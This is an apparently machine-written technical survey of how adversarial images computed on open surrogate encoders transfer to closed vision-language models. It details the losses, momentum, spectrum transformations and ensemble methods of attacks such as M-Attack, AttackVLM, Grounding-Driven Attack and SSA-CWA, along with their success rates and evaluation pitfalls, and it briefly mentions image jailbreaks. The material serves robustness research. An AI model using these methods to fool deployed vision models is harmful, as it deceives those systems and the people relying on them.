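# Techniques for making adversarial images transfer to unseen vision-language models

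## How an adversarial image is made on one model and tried on another

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misread it. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and later on vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text or score how well the two match. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their makers keep the inner workings private. An attacker who cannot inspect a private model can still compute the altered picture on an open one, the surrogate model, and then show it to the private one, the victim model. If the victim also misreads the picture, the image has transferred.

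Transfer rates can be high. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the pixels of 100 pictures by at most 16 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The attack succeeded on 60% of the pictures with GPT-6 Astra and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, where success meant that the model's description resembled a description of a different picture chosen in advance.

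### How a picture enters the model

Most vision-language models that answer in text have a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, in that order. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this structure for Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from the others. With patches 14 pixels wide, a picture 448 pixels square gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, and one 896 pixels square gives 4,096. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists these sizes for the open models InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3.

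The last layer gives one vector per patch, called a patch token. Many encoders also give a global token, a single vector that summarises the whole image but loses detail. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict how well models built on 70 different encoders would perform. Comparing images patch by patch gave a rank correlation of 0.55 with actual performance, against 0.19 for comparing single summary vectors.

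The connector is a small network that converts patch tokens into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that also merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token, which would turn 1,024 patches into 256 tokens. The resulting vectors are placed in the language model's context alongside the words of the question. The language model never receives the pixels, so anyone who can change the encoder's output can change all the visual information the model uses to answer.

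### CLIP, and why open encoders can stand in for closed ones

Many surrogates belong to one family of encoders. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and trains both on captioned pictures from the web. Each encoder outputs an embedding, the vector that represents the image or the text, and training compares embeddings by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

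The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths drop out. A training batch of $N$ captioned pictures allows $N^2$ pairings of picture and caption, of which $N$ are correct. For picture $i$, with embedding $u_i$ and captions $v_1,\dots,v_N$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

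where $\tau$ is a small number that sharpens the contrast. The loss falls as the picture moves towards its own caption and away from the other $N-1$, which is why the method has the name contrastive training. A matching term does the same for each caption. SigLIP, a later encoder, replaces this softmax objective with a sigmoid loss, as *Firebolt-VL* (2026) notes, and so treats each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch.

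This kind of training tends to give pictures with the same content similar embeddings, even when their pixels differ. The cosine similarity between two image embeddings therefore roughly measures whether the pictures show the same thing. It is also a smooth function of the pixels, which an attacker needs.

Open encoders can stand in for those of unseen models because many models use encoders with related origins. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5 as feeding the output of a CLIP encoder directly to the language model. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is first trained on a CLIP-style objective, and Qwen3-VL's starts from the published weights of SigLIP-2. But Qwen's developers then trained all parts of Qwen3-VL together on more than two trillion tokens, which changed the encoder too. Other encoders are less closely related because they learn from images without captions. The makers of closed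 models do not publish their encoders, so any relationship has to be inferred, and the best evidence for it is that transfer succeeds at all.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker would like the victim's answer to match a chosen description, but has no way to compute how that answer changes with each pixel. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, the paper behind the method M-Attack, follow earlier work in putting a solvable problem in its place. They take a source image $x$, the picture to alter, and a target image $x_t$, the picture whose content the victim should report. With $f$ as the surrogate's encoder, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

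$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Under this constraint, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, but any number of values may change. In a 224 × 224 colour image, all 150,528 values, three per pixel, may change by the full $\epsilon$.

People can sometimes see the changes made at a budget of 16, the most common choice. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures, and the participants spotted 42% of the altered ones at budget 16 and 27% at budget 8. Visibility also depends on the method used. In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked ten people to pick the 20 most altered-looking pictures out of 40, all altered at budget 16. The participants picked 84% of those made with AnyAttack, a method that trains a network to produce perturbations, and 32%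 of those made with M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack.

### Signs, projection and momentum

The usual way to solve the problem comes from work on classifiers, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review. The attacker computes the gradient of the objective, a list that gives for each pixel value the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the similarity. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign and moves every value by the whole budget at once. The iterated version takes many small steps:

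$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the budget's edge.

With a budget of 16 and a step size of 1, a pixel value that starts at 120 must stay between 104 and 136. Each positive gradient, whatever its size, raises the value by 1, so it reaches 136 after sixteen such steps. A seventeenth would make it 137, but projection returns it to 136. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 135. M-Attack runs for 300 steps, enough to cross the permitted range of 32 about nine times, so a pixel's final value reflects the later gradients more than the first few. A value that starts at 250 can only move between 234 and 255, because 255 is the maximum.

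Repeated steps can make an adversarial image transfer less well than a single large step. Wang and colleagues attacked a classifier called ResNet-50 at budget 16 and tried the resulting images on twelve other models and defences. Repeated steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, against 49.2% for the single step. On the other twelve, repeated steps averaged 21.7%, against 28.7% for the single step, because they had fitted the images to peculiarities of the surrogate.

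Momentum reduces this overfitting. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$m_{k+1}=\mu\,m_k+\frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert_1},\qquad x_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})\big)$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade, and the division stops one large gradient from swamping the rest. Suppose that three successive scaled gradients at the pixel above are +5, +3 and −2, in arbitrary units, with $\mu=1$. Plain steps give 121, 122, 121. The running sum is 5, 8 and then 6, still positive, so momentum gives 121, 122, 123. A direction that recurs survives, and a passing reversal does not. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the average on the twelve other models from 21.7% to 33.1%. (Their own averages, 27.7% and 38.3%, include the surrogate.)

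*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced the technique, which won both attack tracks of Google Brain's NIPS 2017 contest. Momentum does not help against every vision-language model. When Li and colleagues added it to M-Attack, the success rate rose from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0, but slipped from 95% to 93% on GPT-4o and fell from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5. One reason may be that the gradients of vision transformers change sharply when a picture shifts by a few pixels.

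### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker may ask

The problem above describes a targeted attack, in which the victim must report chosen content. An untargeted attack is much easier because it requires only wrong content, so the attacker can push the embedding away from that of the source image in any direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the best scores in the 2017 contest as 0.78 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones, where 1 means success on every image against every defence. The 0.40 overstates how well targeted attacks transfer, because the winning team saw no targeted transfer in its own trials and computed its targeted images on widely used models instead of relying on transfer.

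In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image without using any of the victim model's scores or answers. In a query attack, the attacker sends the victim many trial images and adjusts them according to its scores or answers, or uses the answers to train a copy of it. Kurakin and colleagues call these two settings "black box without probing" and "black box with probing."

Published work does not always keep making an image fully separate from testing it. In the M-Attack experiments, Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.75 for Claude 3.5 and 1 for the other victim models, because 0.75 had worked better on Claude. That setting therefore depended on queries to the victim, although no individual image did. The benefit was small, with a success rate of about 29% instead of 26%.

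### Three measures of success

A classifier's label can be checked directly, but a vision-language model writes a sentence, and someone has to decide whether it describes the target. Most recent papers use a language model as the judge. The victim model describes both the adversarial image and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. M-Attack counts a score above 0.3 as a success. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents MPCAttack, requires a score above 0.5. For untargeted attacks, it compares the description of the adversarial image with that of the source image and counts a score below 0.5 as a success.

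The threshold matters a great deal. In M-Attack's instructions to the judge, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 stand for descriptions that share a general theme and otherwise differ. The M-Attack paper gives success rates at several thresholds on 1,000 images:

| Similarity threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o | AnyAttack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack on Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
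| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When the success threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, M-Attack's lead over AnyAttack on GPT-4o grows from twofold to more than sevenfold, and on Claude 3.5 the two methods swap places. The 95% reported for M-Attack on GPT-4o comes from 100 images at 0.3. A rerun for the MPCAttack paper, on 1,000 images at 0.5, gave 57.6%. This is close to the 61.4% in the table, so the difference in threshold explains most of the 37-point gap between the two papers.

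The untargeted test can also mislead, because a victim model may describe a picture differently for reasons that have little to do with the attack. In Li and colleagues' MPCAttack experiments, AnyAttack passed the untargeted test on 42.2% of images with Claude 3.5 and the targeted test on 0.4%. Without a score comparing two descriptions of the same clean picture, nobody can tell how much of the 42.2% is due to the attack. The choice of judge may also matter, because GPT-6.1 Sol is both the judge and one of the victims in the M-Attack-V2 experiments.

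Keyword matching is meant to be a firmer test. In the M-Attack paper, Li and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o look for those words or close synonyms in the victim model's description. The keyword matching rate is the share of images for which the fraction of keywords matched reaches a chosen threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. For an image with three keywords, these thresholds require at least one, at least two or all three to match.

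The loosest level, 0.25, can count chance matches as successes, because a common word can turn up in the description of almost any picture. On GPT-6 Astra, AttackVLM, an early method with a single surrogate, scores 13–14% at this level but 0–2% with the judge, so a 13% score there indicates almost no real success. The strictest level can miss successes, since a short, accurate description may omit a keyword. On GPT-4o, M-Attack scores 13% at that level but 95% with the judge. No level penalizes source content that remains, so a description that mentions both pictures can pass.

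Earlier vision-language pretraining models, such as CLIP, ALBEF and TCL, learn to match images with captions, and researchers mostly test them on retrieval, where the model ranks a pool of captions by how well they fit a picture. An attack succeeds at rank 1 if none of the picture's own captions comes first, and at rank 10 if none is among the first ten. Rank 1 is easy to pass because the attack succeeds even when a caption for a similar scene ranks just above the right one, although the model has barely misread the picture. Rank 10 is stricter, but its difficulty depends on the size of the pool. Neither success rate shows what the model took the picture to be, and both can include pictures that the model already got wrong before the attack, unless researchers remove them.

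### The usual test images

The standard test pictures come from the 2017 contest. Kurakin and colleagues collected 1,000 images for development and 5,000 for the final round, labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, and checked the labels by hand. The MPCAttack paper calls the set a subset of ImageNet, but it shares only ImageNet's categories, and none of its pictures had appeared in a public dataset. The customary budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 also come from the contest, which assigned one at random to each batch of images.

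*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge whether altered images look natural, avoids this set because some of its images have watermarks or look edited even before an attack. The images are also all the same size, which is unrealistic. And because they have been public since 2017, they may be in the training data of both surrogate and victim models.

For M-Attack, Li and colleagues drew 100 of these images, resized them to 224 × 224 pixels and gave each a target. Later papers have largely kept that design, although 100 pairs leave a sampling error of several percentage points. Runs of 1,000 pairs are less common for keyword matching because the targets have to be labelled with keywords. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the keywords for 900 of their 1,000 targets. On the 100 targets that people had labelled, the model's keywords led to the same verdict as the human ones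 in 87–93% of cases, depending on the level.

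## Matching embeddings instead of outputs, as in AttackVLM

AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) presented in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, leaves out the language model and optimises an image based only on the embedding an image encoder produces for it. Most later transfer attacks on vision-language models do the same. An attacker could instead optimise the image for a particular answer by backpropagating through an entire open model.

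### Losses on the output

Older attacks on classifiers used the model's output. A classifier assigns an image $x$ a probability $p_y(x)$ for each category $y$, and the attacker uses the gradient of $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$ to choose the perturbation $\delta$. An untargeted attack raises this loss for the true category, and a targeted attack lowers it for a category the attacker chooses.

Such a loss can transfer because the outputs of classifiers trained on the same categories have the same meaning, even if the classifiers compute them differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of a small classifier from different random starting points. Pixel changes that made some copies output a chosen category worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. This was an easy case, since the copies shared an architecture and training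 data.

The output of a vision-language model is a sentence. For a question $q$ and a chosen answer made of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, the matching loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

$$\ell(x+\delta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p\,(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\,x+\delta,\,q)$$

Lowering the loss on a target answer makes the model more likely to write that answer. *MirrorCheck* (2024), a paper on defences, describes an untargeted attack that instead raises the loss on a given caption.

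To compute the gradient of this loss, the attacker works back through the language model, the connector and the encoder in turn. With $z$ as the connector's output, and $J_M$ and $J_f$ as the matrices that describe how the outputs of the connector and the encoder change with their inputs, the gradient at the pixels is

$$\nabla_x\,\ell=J_f^{\top}\,J_M^{\top}\,\nabla_z\,\ell$$

The product $J_M^{\top}\nabla_z\ell$ sets the direction the attack pushes the encoder's output, and it depends entirely on the surrogate's connector and language model. A victim model with the same encoder but a separately trained connector may require a very different direction. An embedding loss avoids this dependence because it sets the direction directly at the encoder's output.

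Gupta and colleagues solve a simple case exactly. Two networks compute the same function, but the second network's internal vectors are rotated versions of the first's. A change to the input harms both networks equally, but a change to the first network's internal vector usually has very little effect when copied to the second. If the rotation is random and the vectors have $H$ entries, the average size of the effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, or 2.5% for 1,024 entries, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

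Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a vision-language model like a change to its internal vectors, since the language model receives only the connector's output. They ran 100 pictures through several open models and found no two models whose connectors produced similar vectors. When they optimised the connector's output vectors directly, using only the language model, the result did transfer to other models. This suggests that the connector blocks transfer more than the language model does. The argument does not cover every image attack, because all models take pixels as input, and pictures optimised on encoders alone do transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had earlier found that image jailbreaks, pictures optimised end to end to make a model comply with harmful requests, transferred little.

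Attacks that aim only for a wrong description show a similar drop. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, ran an output-loss attack on the open model BLIP-2. It succeeded on 84.4% of pictures with BLIP-2, but on only 23–28% with LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. An embedding attack computed on a CLIP encoder reached 41.8% on LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, and 22–25% on the other three. Leaving out the connector therefore helped when the surrogate and victim shared an encoder and made almost no difference otherwise, though the comparison is rough because the two attacks used different surrogates. The embedding attack took 5.6 seconds per picture, and the output-loss attack took 28.4.

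*Attack Bard* (Dong et al., 2023) reports 22% success against Google's Bard for an embedding attack and 10% for an attack that tried to make the model write a chosen sentence. These figures don't establish which approach transfers better, because the embedding attack only had to push the image away from its original content.

### AttackVLM's two losses

AttackVLM starts from a sentence $c$ that the victim should produce. With $f$ as the surrogate's image encoder and $g$ as its text encoder, the first of its two losses matches the altered picture to the sentence:

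$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ f(x+\delta)^{\top}g(c)$$

The second uses a text-to-image model $h$, such as Stable Diffusion, to draw the sentence, and matches the altered picture to the drawing:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ f(x+\delta)^{\top}f(h(c))$$

When the embeddings have length 1, these products are cosine similarities. The image-to-image loss is then the objective that M-Attack later adopted, with $h(c)$ as the target image. The attacker needs only the image $h(c)$, not gradients from $h$, so a closed image generator or a photograph would also work.

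Zhao, Pang and colleagues had reason to distrust the image-to-text loss, because earlier research had suggested that models of this kind treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words. That would make similarity a poor guide to whether a picture and a caption match. Their measurements on the surrogates point to another weakness. On one CLIP encoder, the drawings had an average similarity of 0.313 to the sentences they illustrated. Photographs altered to match the drawings reached 0.302, and photographs altered to match the sentences reached 0.570. Since the drawings do show the scene, most of the rise to 0.570 must come from something other than resembling a picture of it, and another encoder is unlikely to share such a shortcut. Zhao, Pang and colleagues call this overfitting and give it as the likely reason the image-to-text loss transferred less well.

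For the transfer tests, they altered photographs from ImageNet by at most 8 steps per pixel value, gave each a random caption from the MS-COCO collection as its target, and asked six open models what the image contained. They scored each answer by comparing its CLIP text embedding with that of the target caption. The results, averaged over five CLIP text encoders, are similarities and not success rates:

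| Victim model | Unaltered picture | Matched to the sentence | Matched to the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

Matching the target image scored higher than matching the target sentence on all six models, but with either loss, the scores for LLaVA and Img2Prompt barely differed from those for unaltered images. BLIP's score changed most, but the paper also lists BLIP as a surrogate, so this result may not reflect transfer between unlike models. The sentence-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals on every text encoder, possibly because of a copying error.

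The paper's strongest results came from adding a query attack. Zhao, Pang and colleagues started with images already matched to the generated target images, then estimated gradients from the victim model's outputs for many slightly varied copies. This raised the score on Img2Prompt from 0.476 to 0.791 and on LLaVA from 0.400 to 0.542.

Without queries, AttackVLM now fails almost completely on commercial models. In their M-Attack-V2 experiments, Zhao, Li and colleagues ran it with each of three CLIP encoders separately, at a pixel budget of 16. It succeeded on 0–5% of pictures across six models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A larger run, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and five of the six models, gave 1–4%. The pixel budget does not seem to be the obstacle, since success was about as low at budgets of 4 and 8. M-Attack-V2 also maximises cosine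 similarity between image embeddings, and it reaches 60–98% on the same six models by using several encoders and many cropped views, so the kind of loss does not seem to be the obstacle either.

### What one matched vector leaves open

A small CLIP encoder's embedding has 512 numbers, while a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values. Any image can therefore be changed slightly in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing its embedding. Many different perturbations bring the image equally close to the target, and the loss does not distinguish those that would also match the target on other encoders from those that work only on the surrogate.

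Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how well a match made on one encoder carried over to others, using 1,000 images and omitting the averaging steps of M-Attack-V2. Images made on a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 0.55 on a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches. They scored 0.09 to 0.21 on three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. There are no scores for unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the 0.55 came from the attack, but the DINOv2 scores are low enough to show that the match was largely lost on those encoders.

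A second gap is that AttackVLM matches only the encoder's global vector. A perturbation can bring that vector close to the target's while many of the patch tokens fed to the language model still carry the content of the source image. The later FOA-Attack also matches patch tokens.

### Grounding-Driven Attack

Zhang and colleagues looked for where encoder attacks lose their effect. A perturbation made on a surrogate encoder must disturb the victim's encoder, and that disturbance must then reach the answer through the victim's connector and language model. To examine both steps, they mapped how much each image patch mattered to different models and kept the top fifth of patches from each map. They measured the overlap between two maps as the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 0.11.

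SigLIP scored 0.156 against one CLIP encoder and 0.095 against another. LLaVA's map scored 0.112 against the map of the CLIP encoder it is built on, which is no better than chance. The patches that weigh most in an encoder therefore do not predict which patches the language model will use, even when the victim model is built on that encoder.

A caption-based map from Grad-ECLIP, an existing method that traces the similarity between a picture and its caption back to the patches that contribute most, did somewhat better. Its overlap with LLaVA's map scored 0.223, which corresponds to sharing roughly 36% of the top patches, where chance would give 20%. Against SigLIP it scored 0.164, hardly above the ordinary CLIP map's 0.156, so the evidence that caption-based maps are a stable guide across models comes mainly from LLaVA. In a masking test, hiding the patches that Grad-ECLIP ranked highest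 removed more keywords from a model's description than hiding the same number at random, which supports their relevance to the answer. VT-Attack, an earlier untargeted attack on encoders, reached only 41% of those high-ranked patches.

The remedy, Grounding-Driven Attack, has two parts. The first moves the perturbation budget towards the patches that matter for the caption. GPT-4o writes a short caption of the source image, Grad-ECLIP gives each pixel a relevance $m_{ij}$, and the limit for that pixel becomes

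$$\epsilon_{ij}=r\,\epsilon+(1-r)\,\epsilon\,\frac{m_{ij}}{\bar m}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average relevance and $r$ is the share of the budget spread evenly. With $\epsilon=8$ and $r=0.2$, a pixel of no relevance may change by 1.6, and one with three times the average relevance by 20.8. The caption need not be good. Captions from BLIP-2, a much weaker model, gave 55.3% success on LLaVA, against 55.4% with GPT-4o's.

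The second part is a loss with three terms, all of which the attacker maximises. The first pushes the picture's embedding away from the caption's. The second pushes all the tokens, global and patch, away from their original values. The third pushes the patches that belong to each noun phrase in the caption away from the average of their original vectors. If the caption mentions a dog, the attack has to disturb the patches across the dog's body, where VT-Attack often changed only a few of them. Every term drives the picture away from its source, so the attack is untargeted. Zhang and colleagues leave a targeted version to future work.

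They tested it on photographs from the Flickr30k collection, with a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate. A judge model saw the original photograph and the victim's description of the altered one, and the attack succeeded if the judge found that the description did not reasonably fit. In the main comparison, Grounding-Driven Attack kept to a budget of 8 only on average, while VT-Attack kept to it at every pixel. A version with the same limit at every pixel makes the comparison fair:

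| Victim model | VT-Attack, limit of 8 | Grounding-Driven Attack, limit of 8 | Grounding-Driven Attack, average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Under equal limits, the new loss gains 3 to 4 points on two models and nothing on Qwen2.5-VL. The rest of the improvement comes from redistributing the budget, which allows much larger changes on the main objects. That may still be a good use of a fixed total amount of change, and by standard measures of image quality, the results are about as close to the originals as those of other attacks. But this part of the improvement does not show that the method transfers better at the same per-pixel budget.

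The choice of surrogate had a larger effect than either part of the method. On LLaVA, success fell from 55.4% with LLaVA's own CLIP encoder to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. With a single surrogate, the attack succeeded on 16.6% of pictures against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0. When Zhang and colleagues combined three CLIP encoders and randomly transformed the picture during the attack, success rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0, and reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4. VT-Attack, with the same two additions, scored 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% on the same three models. Most of the 63-point rise on GPT-4o therefore came from the extra encoders and the random transformations, both of which attackers had long used against classifiers.

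## Random image transformations and flat optima, as in SSA-CWA

The random transformations that helped Grounding-Driven Attack come from work on classifiers. An attacker with only a few surrogates changes the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on how one model responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. The attacker can also look for a perturbation that still works when its pixels change slightly. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in an attack called SSA-CWA and tested it on Bard.

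### How a transformation changes the gradient

At each step, the attacker applies a random transformation $T$ to the current image, computes the gradient on the result, and backpropagates it through $T$ to the untransformed pixels. The finished image keeps its original size and layout.

Resizing and padding shift the content relative to the network's filters or patches, so each gradient reflects a different alignment. Scaling multiplies every pixel value by a factor such as one half, which changes how strongly the network's layers respond. Mixing adds a faint copy of a picture from another category, so the gradient points toward changes that still work alongside unrelated content. Block shuffling and rotation rearranges and rotates blocks of the picture. This breaks up an object's overall shape, so the gradient depends more on local detail.

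If shifting an image simply shifts its gradient, an attack can blur a single gradient instead of averaging the gradients of many shifted copies. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +6, −3 and +6, averaging the middle value with its two neighbours changes it to +3. A sign step then raises the middle pixel instead of lowering it, which makes the perturbation smoother. This shortcut works well for convolutional classifiers such as ResNet-50, whose gradients Zhao and colleagues found to be fairly stable under small shifts. It works less well for vision transformers, which most attacks on vision-language models use as surrogates.

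An attacker can also average the gradients from several transformations in one step:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(T_i(x))\big)$$

Each combination of a transformation $T_i$ and the surrogate $f$ is a different function of the original pixels, so the average is the gradient for an ensemble of $n$ surrogates. This ensemble needs only one trained network, but its members share that network's weights and therefore many of its peculiarities. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method, Ghost Networks, which creates extra surrogates by randomly altering a network's internals. On nine models and defences that were not surrogates, it averaged 30% success, compared with 52% for an ensemble of four separately trained classifiers.

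### How the transformations rank

In their untargeted ResNet-50 tests, Wang and colleagues also compared 19 input transformations, using momentum and ten steps on 1,000 images. These are average success rates on the twelve other models and defences:

| Transformation before each gradient | Average success |
|---|---|
| None, momentum only | 33.1% |
| Translation, by blurring the gradient | 33.9% |
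| Scaling of pixel values | 43.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 45.6% |
| Mixing with another image | 53.0% |
| Spectrum noise | 66.3% |
| Block shuffling and rotation | 71.9% |
| Learned combination of transformations (L2T) | 74.5% |
| Random operators with added perturbations (OPS) | 90.4% |

Translation seems to add almost nothing on average, but it had opposite effects on DiffPure and Swin. It raised success from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, a defence that purifies the picture with a diffusion model, perhaps because a smoother perturbation is harder to remove. Success on Swin, a vision transformer, fell from 28.1% to 19.0%.

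Some methods use more gradients per step than others, so the comparison does not equalise computing time. Random resizing and padding uses one transformed copy, while a variant called DEM averages over several copies of different sizes and reaches 65.5%, close to the figure for spectrum noise. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect the number of gradients rather than the kind of transformation.

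The ranking also changes when the attack is targeted, as most recent attacks on vision-language models are. With 300 steps, success rates fell to 17.2% for block shuffling and rotation, 33.8% for OPS and 53.0% for L2T. Wang and colleagues did not test spectrum noise in targeted attacks. Success in untargeted attacks on classifiers is therefore a poor guide to which transformation would best make a victim model report content the attacker chose.

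Many papers in this field chose weak baselines, according to the same review. Variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, averages 49% on the twelve other models and defences. Two later methods, AdaMSI-FGM and AI-FGTM, average 35% and 31%, and AI-FGTM does worse than plain momentum. Some papers on input transformations compared their methods only with ones that don't transform the image, which are easier to outperform. Others tested adversarial images as floating-point numbers, although a real target model receives an image file with rounded pixel values. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the image before testing it and reporting how much computation the method uses.

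### The spectrum transformation

The "SSA" in SSA-CWA stands for spectrum simulation attack. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. With $D$ as this transform, the attacker computes

$$T(x)=D^{-1}\big(R\odot D(x+\xi)\big)$$

where $\xi$ is random noise added to the pixels, $R$ is a grid of random factors around 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each wave's strength by its own factor. A wave of strength 40 might become 24 in one copy and 56 in another. Objects stay where they were, but the balance between coarse shapes and fine texture changes.

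Backpropagation applies the same reweighting to the gradient, so if $g$ is the gradient at the transformed image, the gradient at the original pixels is $D^{-1}(R\odot D(g))$. Averaging over many draws of $R$ and $\xi$ favours changes that help the attack under many balances of coarse and fine detail. Models differ in how much they rely on each, so the transformation partly imitates a change of model. Dong and colleagues therefore group it with methods that adjust one model to simulate many.

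### Flat loss and agreeing gradients

The other half of the name, CWA, stands for common weakness attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, start from the loss that an unseen model would assign to the finished picture, where a low loss means that the attack succeeds. Let $p_i$ be the nearest point at which the loss of model $i$ is lowest, and let $H_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves there. For a picture $x$ near $p_i$, the loss exceeds its minimum by about

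$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

For a single pixel with curvature 4 and distance 2, this excess is $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot2^2=8$. Either cutting the curvature to 1 or halving the distance reduces it to 2. An attacker can therefore look for a point where the loss is flat, or for one close to the optima of many models. Chen and colleagues call a point with both properties a common weakness. Their bound on the average excess loss assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models. The attacker also cannot measure curvature or distance on the victim, and so has to assume that the surrogates are representative.

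The distance to each surrogate's optimum is hard to compute, so the attack uses the surrogates' gradients $g_i$ instead. For $n$ surrogates and a constant $C$ that depends on curvature, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x-p_i\rVert^2\le-\frac{2C}{n}\sum_{j<i}g_i^{\top}g_j$$

A squared distance cannot be negative, so this can hold only where the gradients conflict on balance, as they do at an optimum of the averaged loss. If two surrogates have gradients of +4 and −4 at one pixel, the gradients cancel and an ordinary ensemble attack stops there, although each surrogate's loss could still fall a good deal. Gradients of +1 and −1 at another point also cancel, but their product is −1 instead of −16, and each surrogate is probably closer to its own optimum.

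Each iteration of the attack starts by moving the picture slightly in the direction that makes the attack worse for the whole ensemble. At a budget of 16, this changes each pixel value by about 1. Improving the picture from there favours flat regions, where a small change weakens the attack little. The attacker then takes one small step for each surrogate in turn, with each gradient scaled to the same length. The momentum update uses the total displacement from the iteration's starting point in place of the gradient.

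Taking the surrogates in turn matters because each gradient is computed after the previous surrogate has already moved the picture. For two surrogates and small steps of size $\beta$, ignoring the scaling and averaging over the two possible orders, the displacement is approximately

$$-\beta\,(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\nabla\big(g_1^{\top}g_2\big)$$

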